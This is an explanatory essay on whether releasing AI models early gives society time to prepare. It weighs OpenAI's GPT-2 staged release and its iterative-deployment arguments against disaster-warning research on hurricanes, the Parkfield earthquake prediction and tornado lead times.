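# Does early public deployment of AI give society time to prepare?

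## What does it mean to say that releasing AI early buys preparation time?

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice for years, partly on the grounds that it gives society time to prepare. If people use weak systems first, the argument goes, lawmakers can write rules, firms can secure their software and workers can rethink their plans before much stronger systems exist. They would not have this time if a developer worked in secret and then released a system far more capable than anything people had used.

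Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy of releasing AI early was controversial at first but has "become the industry standard". If early release gives society time to prepare, a company can count each launch as a contribution to safety; otherwise, it needs some other justification for the launch.

Staged release, a related term, means giving access to one model in steps, from a few trusted users to everyone. OpenAI tried staged release before iterative deployment, and the argument over what the company was doing still shapes what people mean by iterative deployment.

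### GPT-2 and the quarrel over it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was releasing only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, impersonations and spam. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure that it was the right decision. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the full model would give the AI community "more time to have a discussion".

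In May, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to releasing it in stages, MIT Technology Review reported. It released a version with 355 million parameters to the public that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave the larger versions early to selected partners, whom it described as working on "societal preparedness" for language models.

Those nine months produced some findings. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI treated the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that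 it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

But OpenAI had little control over the timetable. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had also trained a model about five times as large by then. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it.

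The claim that early release gives society time to prepare took its full form after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The company argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. It wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

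In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out almost at once that this argument does not support releasing at full speed. Taken at face value, it implies releasing a model, waiting until society has adapted to it and researchers have learned what they can, and then releasing the next. OpenAI, however, had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Waiting for *full* adaptation is probably too strict a standard, since nobody could say when it had happened, but OpenAI had not specified any interval between releases.

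Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the case for early release on a contrast between two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous" world, AI suddenly goes from solving toy problems to changing everything. No earlier system resembles the one that matters, so people can only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one point in a long series, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now held the continuous view and attributed its earlier caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view.

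Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write the 2019 announcement, objected strongly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage as saying that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage wrote that none of the caution depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried that if OpenAI treats the episode as a mistake, people with concerns will look alarmist and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone will slow down.

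The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. "100%" is a little strong, because the plan for a staged release came only in May, three months after the decision to withhold the full model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the episode similarly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Nobody knew what effects the full model would have, and releasing it in steps was a way to find out while OpenAI could still stop. GPT-2 may have been a false alarm, but that became clear only afterwards.

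The dispute about history is also about what iterative deployment means. Brundage takes it to include waiting, restricting access and checking results before the next step. Without these, the term means little more than shipping products often. Altman has since partly agreed with Brundage. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The essay also has the plainest recent wording of the claim that early release buys preparation time: society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and doing so "requires time". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 Altman was asking for limits on superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, was asking for a speed limit on development.

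### Three benefits in one sentence

OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative deployment lists three benefits in one sentence: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get to use the technology. Each benefit needs separate evidence because each depends on different people doing different things.

There is good evidence that developers learn from early release. When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation. The company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff found and stopped hundreds of people attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Staff had also capped the length of the model's outputs because they expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study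 showed that such caps had little effect on violations. They probably would not have learned all this in a laboratory.

Users clearly benefit from early release, since there are so many of them. But OpenAI can get better at filtering medical spam without any hospital or ministry changing what it does, and millions of people can enjoy a chatbot without preparing for its successors. So evidence that developers learn or users benefit isn't evidence that society is getting ready. Only that last claim is about preparation time, and the discussion from here on focuses on it.

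### What has to happen for release to buy time

For a release to leave society better prepared, four things have to happen in order:

1. People notice the release.
2. They take it as a sign of what is coming, and don't treat it as just another product.
3. They act on it.
4. They finish in time, and what they have done fits the later system.

Early release gives society time to prepare only if every step in this chain happens, and the second is easy to overlook. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails has noticed AI but may still have no idea where it is heading. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

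GPT-2 shows how the fourth link can fail even when the first three hold. Researchers noticed the model, saw that better text generators would follow and promptly began working on ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, short of the 99.9% accuracy or more that the company had estimated a deployed system would likely need. OpenAI also expected detection to get harder as models grew. It acknowledges in its 2025 essay that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description.

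Three terms from disaster research help describe the timing. Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. A protective action is a harm-reducing response to the warning, such as evacuating, patching software or passing a law. Usable time is the lead time left for that action once people have noticed the warning, believed it and decided what to do. Suppose a model appears five years before a dangerous successor, and a parliament spends four of those years arguing about whether the danger is real. Only one year of usable time remains, so a law that takes two years to draft and bring into force will arrive too late despite the early warning.

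All of this has to be set against what would have happened otherwise. The alternative to releasing a model is rarely that nobody builds it. The developer could hold the same model back, or show it without releasing it, by publishing test results, giving demonstrations or letting selected partners try it. Early release buys time only if it beats those options, and it can shift two dates at once: the date when people start to prepare and the date when the dangerous system arrives. So:

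time gained = (how much sooner people start preparing) − (how much sooner the dangerous system arrives)

As an invented example, if a release makes people start preparing three years sooner but also brings the danger one year closer, society gains two years of preparation time. If it brings the danger four years closer, society loses a year. Most statements of the claim mention only the earlier start.

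OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) is unusual in raising the comparison. The company argued that iterative deployment had brought people into the conversation more effectively than if they had lacked "firsthand experience with these tools". That is plausible, and Altman has recalled that the idea of AGI stopped sounding crazy after ChatGPT and GPT-4. But OpenAI did not compare the effect of using these tools with the effect of only seeing or reading about a model.

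GPT-2 is again the nearest thing to such a case. OpenAI published samples and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration, which was enough to start a public argument. In June 2019, before releasing the full model, the company testified in Congress about synthetic media. Smaller versions were already public by then, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can notice a model they cannot use. How much access is necessary also depends on who needs the warning. Changing public opinion may well take a product that everybody can try, but a private demonstration would probably be enough for the maintainers of critical software. A complication is that a developer may keep using a model it holds back, which opens an internal-public gap, meaning a difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use.

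### What preparing would consist of

"Time to adapt" means little until someone says what people would do with the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a usable answer by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. In this sense, people adapt by changing things other than the AI itself.

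Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can step in before each of the last three stages, to avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to its computers. The company can make this harder by keeping staff names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train employees to spot such emails and limit who may open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (remedy).

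The same scheme works for bigger threats. To deal with attacks on a power grid, governments could agree to prosecute the attackers across borders, defenders could use AI to find and patch flaws, and cities could give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid. The options for dealing with election manipulation range from criminalising it to rerunning the vote. Some of these measures take weeks and others take many years, so a lead time that is ample for training staff may be far too short to agree a treaty. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gives a similar list when it compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash testing. The comparison is slightly awkward for the claim about time, since most of those measures came after cars had already killed a great many people.

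Bernardi and colleagues describe adapting as a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Early information makes the assessment more accurate and gives people longer to respond. Much of that information does not depend on public release. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists, and outsiders can test it for dangerous capabilities before launch. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. Deployment adds knowledge of how people use a system and what goes wrong.

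Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to AI companies because it gives society more time to put adaptations in place, and because limited release is a chance to monitor use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, likewise describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious actors and research possible harms, and warns that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can also cut this time short. When Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after the first hosted version appeared.

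The recommendation is for staged release, and it is easily mistaken for support for early release in general. Staged release gains time by making most people wait. It lengthens the adaptation buffer, the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use this time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Releasing a model to everyone on the first day uses up the buffer for that model, in the hope that society will be better prepared for the next one.

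People may not use the time they gain. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known responses go unused: too few people share an understanding of what to do, institutions lack the money or skill to do it, and countries fail to coordinate. As an example, they note that measures to reduce smoking came decades after people widely understood its harm.

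## How does a warning turn into protective action?

Disaster researchers have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades: why some people leave and others stay home when officials warn of a flood or storm. In *Communication of emergency public warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) drew on more than 200 studies of warnings and people's responses to them. They found that much depends on the message, including who sends it, how credible and accurate it is, and whether it is consistent. People's age, gender and earlier experience also matter.

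This literature describes a sequence in which people receive a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that the danger applies to them, check the warning with others and choose what to do. The process can fail at any step, so a warning that everyone hears may still protect few people.

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, gave the sequence a more formal structure. Nothing happens until a person has received a warning, paid attention to it and understood the words. The person then forms a view of the threat, of the actions that might protect against it, and of the people and institutions involved, such as scientists, officials and employers. These views help the person answer five questions, usually in this order:

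1. Is the threat real?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of these is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

Anyone who gets stuck on a question tends to stop and look for more information, and may still be looking when the hazard arrives.

### Where warnings fail

Some warnings never reach the people in danger. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but many residents listened to Spanish-language stations and missed them. On parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the signal from the government's weather radio.

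Warnings are easy to misunderstand. Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990) point out in *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that one person may take a 50% chance to mean that something will certainly happen, and another that it probably won't. Technical terms such as "millirem" mean nothing to many people.

People tend to treat their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they aren't, which makes warnings harder to believe. Researchers have found that people respond more to a threat when they believe in it, including in floods, volcanic eruptions, hurricanes and nuclear emergencies. People are more likely to believe a warning that is specific, consistent with other warnings, repeated and official. But someone can believe that a hurricane is coming and still not expect it to damage their own home. Disaster researchers therefore usually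 measure perceived risk by asking people whether they themselves expect to be killed or injured, to have their property damaged, or to have their work or school disrupted.

People commonly check a warning with others, a behaviour researchers call milling. They ring relatives, look outside, switch channels and watch the neighbours. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), they do this whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Milling can eventually make people more willing to follow official advice, but it uses up time they could use to protect themselves.

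Even people who believe a warning may not know what to do. Officials who find contamination in a water supply often tell residents to boil their drinking water without explaining whether they also need boiled water for ice, brushing teeth or rinsing vegetables. Others know what to do but can't do it, because they have no car or their family is scattered across town.

People have particular trouble deciding whether to act now. Protection takes time and money they would rather spend on something else, so they put it off until the danger looks immediate. Many wait until the last minute to evacuate before a hurricane, when traffic and bad weather have already slowed the roads. Lindell and Perry think the problem is worse for hazards with no predicted date. A two-in-three chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years gives people little reason to bolt their houses to the foundations now rather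 than later, and they tend to follow the news passively until disaster strikes.

It is uncertain how far people go through these stages one by one. Lindell and Perry accept that few people follow every step in order, and that a very credible or powerful source can get immediate compliance without explaining anything. Mileti and colleagues tried to measure understanding, belief and personal relevance separately, but could not tell them apart in their data. The sequence is probably best used as a list of things that can go wrong.

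### Who leaves before a hurricane

Much of the statistical evidence concerns hurricanes, because they threaten the same coasts repeatedly and researchers can survey residents afterwards. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2016), Huang, Lindell and Prater used a statistical meta-analysis to combine 38 studies of what people did when a real hurricane threatened with 11 studies of what people said they would do in an imagined one. They searched for work written in English between 1991 and 2014, according to Evidence Aid's *Factors that influence an individual’s decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (2024).

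Several factors predicted evacuation consistently. People were more likely to leave if they:

- received an official warning
- lived in a mobile home
- lived in an area at risk
- could see storm conditions for themselves
- saw how other people were responding
- expected the storm to affect them severely

Other characteristics, especially demographic ones, had weaker effects, and *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* suggests that these effects may be indirect. This is encouraging for officials because they can't change the age of the people on a coast, but they can decide whether to issue a warning and describe what the storm will do to a mobile home.

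These results are only correlations, and the predictors overlap, since people who live on low ground have good reason to expect severe damage. The wider evidence also comes mostly from the United States, which accounted for 71 of the 83 articles in Evidence Aid's broader review of evacuation before natural disasters, *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024).

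A hurricane is also an easy case in one respect, because it has a name and a forecast track, it arrives within days, and everyone knows what evacuating means. AI developers claim to give society years of notice about something much less definite.

### Parkfield: a warning with years to spare

Attempts to teach people about distant hazards had produced mixed results before Parkfield. Mileti and colleagues describe a study in Topeka in which residents who received flood plain maps became no more aware of the danger. A flood brochure elsewhere led more families to adopt emergency plans, but a hurricane awareness programme lowered people's sense of risk.

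Parkfield is a ranching settlement on California's San Andreas fault, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In April 1985 the director of the US Geological Survey announced a more than 90% chance that another would strike by 1993, and a smaller chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake. This was the first earthquake prediction the country's official evaluation council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*.

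The prediction was national news. Then, in spring 1988, California's Office of Emergency Services posted a brochure to all 122,000 households in the area at risk. The brochure was close to an ideal warning. It mapped the expected epicentre with rings around it, described the likely damage and explained how officials would issue a further warning if instruments suggested an earthquake within 72 hours. It also listed about 20 ways to prepare, six ways to reduce damage, and telephone numbers for more information.

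A year later Mileti and colleagues surveyed households in Coalinga and Paso Robles, each about 25 miles from Parkfield, and in Taft, about 75 miles away. A severe earthquake in 1983 had wrecked most of Coalinga's business district.

| | Coalinga | Paso Robles | Taft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the prediction | 94% | 86% | 65% |
| Recalled that the earthquake was due by 1993 | 45% | 40% | 23% |
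| Expected it to harm their family or finances within a few years | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Did not regard their household as adequately prepared | 63% | 78% | 81% |

Nearly everyone near Parkfield knew about the earthquake prediction, but in every town fewer than half the respondents could correctly recall any given detail of it. The change in their sense of risk was more impressive. People usually find it easier to accept that an earthquake will hurt them in the distant future than in the next few years, but many respondents accepted the nearer danger.

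People mostly took quick, cheap precautions. In Paso Robles, 31% found out what to do during an earthquake and 28% stockpiled emergency supplies, but only four of 357 people helped form a neighbourhood group. Across the three towns, 13% to 23% rearranged household items to make them safer, 10% to 20% bought earthquake insurance, and 7% to 17% strengthened their houses, for example by bolting them to their foundations.

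These figures probably overstate the campaign's effect. Between 31% and 52% of the households approached in each town returned the questionnaire, and people who had done something about earthquakes were presumably more likely to answer. The study also had no comparison area without a prediction, so some of these households might have prepared anyway. Mileti and colleagues call the brochure a "public information success", which is fair, but they admit that they do not know how to persuade people to take the slower and more expensive steps, or how to get a larger share of people to do anything.

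#### What moved people to act

*The Causal Sequence of Risk Communication in the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Mileti and Fitzpatrick, 1992) applied path analysis to the survey to work out how information had led to action. This method starts from a proposed chain of causes and estimates the strength of each link while holding the other factors constant. A coefficient of 0 means no link, and larger values mean stronger links.

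In all three towns, the strongest predictor of preparing was whether people had looked for more information themselves. Mileti and colleagues put this link at 0.54 in Taft, 0.43 in Paso Robles and 0.51 in Coalinga. People were more likely to look for information if they had received messages from many sources and through many channels (0.25 to 0.40), or if they knew someone else who was preparing (0.16 to 0.20). Perceived risk was directly linked to preparing only in Paso Robles, and only weakly (0.12). Otherwise, it affected preparing by prompting people to look for more information.

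Mileti and Fitzpatrick conclude that official information leads people to act indirectly, by setting off a search in which they talk to each other and settle on their own idea of the risk and of what to do. That is plausible, but a single survey can't establish whether the search came before the decision to act, because someone who has already decided to strap down the water heater will also look up how to do it.

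#### When the alert came

On the night of 19 October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Parkfield set off the 72-hour alert described in the brochure. The Geological Survey put the chance of the larger earthquake within three days at 37% or more. Fitzpatrick and O'Brien travelled to the area while the alert was still running and interviewed officials and residents in 13 towns for *Social Response to the First "A" Alert* (1992).

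Most local institutions acted quickly. County emergency offices opened their operations centres within hours. Fire departments with paid crews drove their engines out of the stations, nearly every school held a drill, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant stopped moving fuel. Frontline firefighters and police officers tended to see the alert as a nuisance or to doubt that anyone could predict earthquakes. They followed orders anyway, because their organisations had emergency plans and had accepted in advance that an alert required a response.

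In Fitzpatrick and O'Brien's interviews, which are not a representative sample, most organisations with a defined job to do before the earthquake did it. The main electricity company, which saw its job as restoring power afterwards, carried on as normal. It could not know beforehand what would break, so it saw no reason to do anything in advance.

The alert expired without the larger earthquake. The original prediction also expired, and the earthquake had still not happened by January 1993, according to LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*. Some county officials had already worried that repeated alerts would lead the public to ignore them, a possibility that researchers have studied.

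### Perceived risk and perceived usefulness

Lindell and Perry doubt that the usual way of getting households to prepare for earthquakes, convincing them that the danger is real, is enough. They draw on the theory of reasoned action from psychology, which holds that people's attitude to an act predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the thing the act concerns. On this view, what someone thinks of strapping down a water heater is a better predictor of whether they will do it than what they think of earthquakes.

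Studies of earthquake preparation partly support this. People are more likely to take a measure, or to intend to, if they think it protects people and property well or is useful for other purposes. As expected, they are less likely to if they think it requires more money, effort or skill, but these effects were small and not statistically significant. Lindell and Perry suspect this is because the studies mostly covered measures that required little of any of these. The Parkfield results are consistent with this explanation, since few households took on the slow and expensive jobs.

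Researchers have also found that people who feel responsible for their own protection do more to prepare. Early research blamed low rates of preparation on a belief that the federal government should deal with earthquakes. Later respondents had come to see preparing as up to the individual.

Only some studies compare perceived risk and perceived usefulness directly, and they disagree:

- *Chemical releases.* *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports four surveys, each of 400 residents of a community with petrochemical plants, between 1995 and 2012. People's views of the protective action and of what others expected of them predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors. Their view of the threat did not.
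- *An imagined hurricane.* In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, the two strongest predictors of intending to leave were the belief that leaving would reduce harm and the belief that staying could get one hurt.
- *A real hurricane.* Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma and again some weeks later. In their initial analysis, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of who left.

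Silver's survey deserves extra weight because it covers real behaviour, while the other two cover intentions. But Floridians needed little persuading that driving away from a hurricane works. Differences in perceived risk may decide who acts when the useful action is obvious, while people's opinion of the action may matter more when it isn't, as with a chemical leak or an earthquake at some unknown date. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Lindell and Perry's review, which found that perceived risk usually matters and that other perceptions sometimes matter more.

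If it is right, AI is a case in which the action needs explaining. Most people have no equivalent of getting in the car.

### A model release as a warning

Mileti and colleagues recommend that a written earthquake warning explain the risk, where and when the earthquake will strike, its effects, what people should do, and where they can learn more. They also recommend that the warning come from official sources and be backed up by other messages. As a warning, the public release of an AI model fits these recommendations poorly.

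| | Parkfield brochure | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An earthquake of about magnitude 6, possibly 7 | None named; people see a capability |
| Place | A map of the affected area | None |
| Date | By 1993, perhaps with 72 hours' further notice | None |
| Recommended action | About 26 specific steps | How to use the product |
| Sender | A state emergency office, citing scientists | The company that sells the product |

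Two earlier earthquake scares suggest that the details in a warning affect whether people prepare. In February 1976 the Geological Survey reported that land near Palmdale, north of Los Angeles, had risen by about 25 centimetres, and that this might or might not be a sign of a coming earthquake. It gave no date or magnitude. Sociologists who studied the response found that nearly everyone believed an earthquake was coming soon, but they found little evidence that households had seriously prepared. In 1980 two American government scientists predicted an earthquake in Lima, Peru, for the summer of 1981. More than half the city's population took some precaution, although the prediction also caused roughly $50 million in economic damage. The two cities differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model release is more like the Palmdale case, where believing that an earthquake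 was coming led to very little preparation.

Trust in the sender can also be a problem. Lindell and Perry list fairness, lack of bias, accuracy and willingness to tell the whole story as the core of trust. A company launching a model has commercial reasons to make it sound both powerful and safe. When its executives warn that much stronger systems are coming, listeners can reasonably wonder whether the warning is advertising.

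Developers can fill some of these gaps by publishing a safety report that names particular hazards and recommends precautions, though they could do that without putting the model on sale.

The best reply in favor of early release is that using a system convinces people in a way that no statement can. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, and disaster research supports it. Seeing storm conditions consistently predicts evacuation. In Coalinga, where most residents had felt the magnitude 4.7 earthquake, school officials called a drill the next day without waiting for official word of the alert. Lindell and Perry also report that people prepare more for earthquakes when everyday events and conversations keep bringing the hazard to mind, regardless of how much personal risk they perceive. An AI product that people use every day could keep the hazards of AI in mind in the same way.

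For some hazards, using AI directly probably takes people most of the way from warning to protective action. A translator who watches a chatbot produce a good translation in seconds does not need a separate explanation of what it might mean for translators, because the threat is plain, personal and close to what they have just seen.

Other hazards, such as a later model that could help break into a hospital's computers, are much harder for users to see. Lindell and Perry note that some natural warning signs, such as the sea drawing back before a tsunami, are ambiguous and easy to misread, and a helpful chatbot may be a similar sign. Seeing colleagues use a chatbot also mainly encourages a person to use one, whereas seeing neighbours pack their cars before a hurricane encourages a household to leave.

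Using AI directly therefore helps people most to believe a warning, and least to decide what to do and whether to do it now. It may also reach the wrong people. The fire chiefs around Parkfield did not need a demonstration of an earthquake to convince them, because they had a plan and a defined signal for starting it. A new model can serve as such a signal for a hospital or a ministry only if someone there has already decided which capability should start the plan and what the staff should then do.

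## Does a longer warning save more?

The case for early release depends on more notice being better than less. Tornadoes allow an unusually direct test of this because the US National Weather Service records when it issues each warning and when the tornado touches down. Researchers can compare minutes of notice with deaths and injuries across thousands of tornadoes.

The economists Sutter and Simmons made the best-known comparison in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties* (2006), and published the full study in 2008. They used data on tornadoes that struck the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002, more than 18,000 of them according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. They used regression to estimate how casualties vary with warning length among tornadoes that are otherwise similar, for instance in strength. Sutter and Simmons grouped the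 warnings by length, so they did not have to assume that every extra minute helps equally.

Warnings reduced injuries by about 32% on average, and by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer warnings, more people died than with no warning. In a later book quoted by TraderPlanet, Simmons and Sutter make a milder claim, that warnings of up to 15 minutes reduce deaths and injuries but longer ones bring "no additional reduction".

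### Why the benefit might stop at 15 minutes

An extra ten minutes of notice is unlikely to kill people, and Simmons did not conclude that it does. He told Live Science that the largest tornadoes stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they nearly always get long warnings. A long warning is therefore partly a sign of a severe storm. The regression controls for tornado strength, but only as well as a six-step damage scale can measure it.

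More recent data show that the raw numbers can be misleading. Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain found in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death* that since late 2007, about 2.2% of tornadoes with advance warning had killed someone, compared with 0.8% of those without. This is because forecasters are better at spotting dangerous storms than weaker ones, and 93% of the deadly tornadoes they warned of were strong.

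There are other explanations, and several could be true at once:

- *Shelter.* The most violent tornadoes destroy ordinary houses. Simmons thought that someone in the path of one, without a reinforced room, would probably fare no better with an hour's warning than with two minutes'.
- *Doubt.* People may decide that a warning was a false alarm if no tornado appears soon. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, pass on this suggestion from Simmons and Sutter's earlier work.
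- *Driving.* Extra time may tempt people to flee by car, which is more dangerous than staying in a house. Eight of the 23 people killed by tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri shortly before the Live Science article were in cars, though Simmons did not know whether they had been trying to escape.

The statistics are also weak. Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and Sutter and Simmons warned that their results for deaths were "highly sensitive to several killer tornadoes". Chatwin and colleagues extended the data to 2023 and found no significant relationship between lead time and deaths. But their comparison of the share of deadly tornadoes at each length of warning didn't adjust for tornado strength, so it can't show whether deaths in violent storms obscure a real benefit from longer warnings.

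Cho and Kurdzo did adjust for it in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*. They analysed tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, controlling for the energy of the storm, the number of people in its path, the share of them in mobile homes and the local record of false alarms. A warning cut deaths and injuries combined by 55%, though their figures for the last ten of those years imply a cut of about 43%. They too found no statistically significant further benefit from longer lead times.

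This result is more striking because they counted any warning issued before the tornado ended, even if it had already touched down. They did so because people farther along its path could still take cover. So the benefit of having a warning at all is large and fairly well established. Extending the warning from 15 minutes to 30 probably helps only a little on average, though deaths are too rare to rule out a modest gain. The apparent rise in deaths with longer warnings looks like an artefact of a few very deadly storms.

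Black and Ashley checked whether a warning was in effect at the time and place of each of 1,136 tornado deaths between 1986 and 2007. About three-quarters of the victims were under a warning when they died.

### What would people do with an hour?

Longer tornado warnings are becoming possible. Forecasters now usually issue a warning when radar shows rotation or someone reports a tornado, which gives around 15 minutes. The Warn-on-Forecast System instead combines current observations with detailed simulations of how a storm will develop. *2025 in a Flash* (NSSL, 2026), from the government laboratory that built the system, reports lead times of up to two hours. The laboratory passed the system to the National Weather Service for demonstration in 2025. *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds* (Lynch, 2026) describes a University of Kansas study of 41 severe storms,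 in which researchers found signals of a coming tornado up to an hour ahead.

Tornado warnings have been getting shorter. Chatwin and colleagues found that 47% of tornadoes had no advance warning in 2012–2023, up from 34% in the four years before, and that very short warnings had become much more common. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but they then give less notice. IDA, an American research institute, found that the Weather Service had mostly met its goal for reducing false alarms since 2011 but had consistently missed its goal for lead time.

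Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues surveyed 320 visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma in 2009 for *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*. On average, the visitors preferred 34 minutes of warning, more than the 13 minutes they were getting but well short of the one to two hours the new technology might offer. Most said a tornado would feel less life-threatening if they had an hour's notice.

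*A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast*, an earlier paper by Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues, gives more detail about what people said they would do. It covers 136 visitors, who answered in their own words and could name several actions.

| Intended action | With 15 minutes | With one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | 74% | 53% |
| Look for more information | 11% | 43% |
| Flee | 7% | 24% |
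| Gather or secure belongings | 4% | 12% |

Some of this is sensible, because the same visitors thought they needed about nine minutes to reach shelter, and someone with an hour has time to turn on the radio first. The row on fleeing is the worrying one. Science News Explores' *Twisters* describes a very close call in Oklahoma in 2013, when people fled in their cars. Kimberly Klockow, who worked on the survey, called it possibly "the worst survival response" to a warning ever seen, even though the people there know tornadoes better than almost anyone.

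Even longer notice seems to change little. In *The Impact of Hours of Advance Notice on Protective Action*, Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that a large tornado would probably hit them in either four or eight hours, assigned at random. The answers were similar, though with eight hours slightly fewer people said they would take shelter, and the share who would do nothing rose to nearly 8%. Many answered as though they had only minutes, and some would have gone straight to their shelter and sat there for hours. Krocak and colleagues suspect people had never thought about what else they could do with hours of notice, and recommend teaching them before such early forecasts become available.

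These are intentions, and the visitors to a weather centre were presumably more interested in weather than most people. McPherson, Thomas and Klockow (2015), in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118*, provide some firmer evidence from an experiment in which 5,564 people played the manager of an airport near a storm. In each of 96 rounds, they could close the airport and lose revenue, or stay open and risk losing twice as much. Some players saw a short warning area on the map, and others saw the long area that a longer lead time would produce. The long area made players at the farthest airport more likely to close, but those at the nearest one less likely. Lengthening a warning seems to make it less clear who is in immediate danger and who can wait.

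In *Southeastern U.S. Residents’ Perceptions and Responses to Evolving Probabilistic Tornado Forecasts* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025), 36 residents saw a two-hour forecast that later turned into a warning. They generally understood the forecast but said it would not worry them immediately. They said they would watch for updates and take the risk to themselves more seriously once the warning came. Waiting is reasonable as long as the warning reaches them in time.

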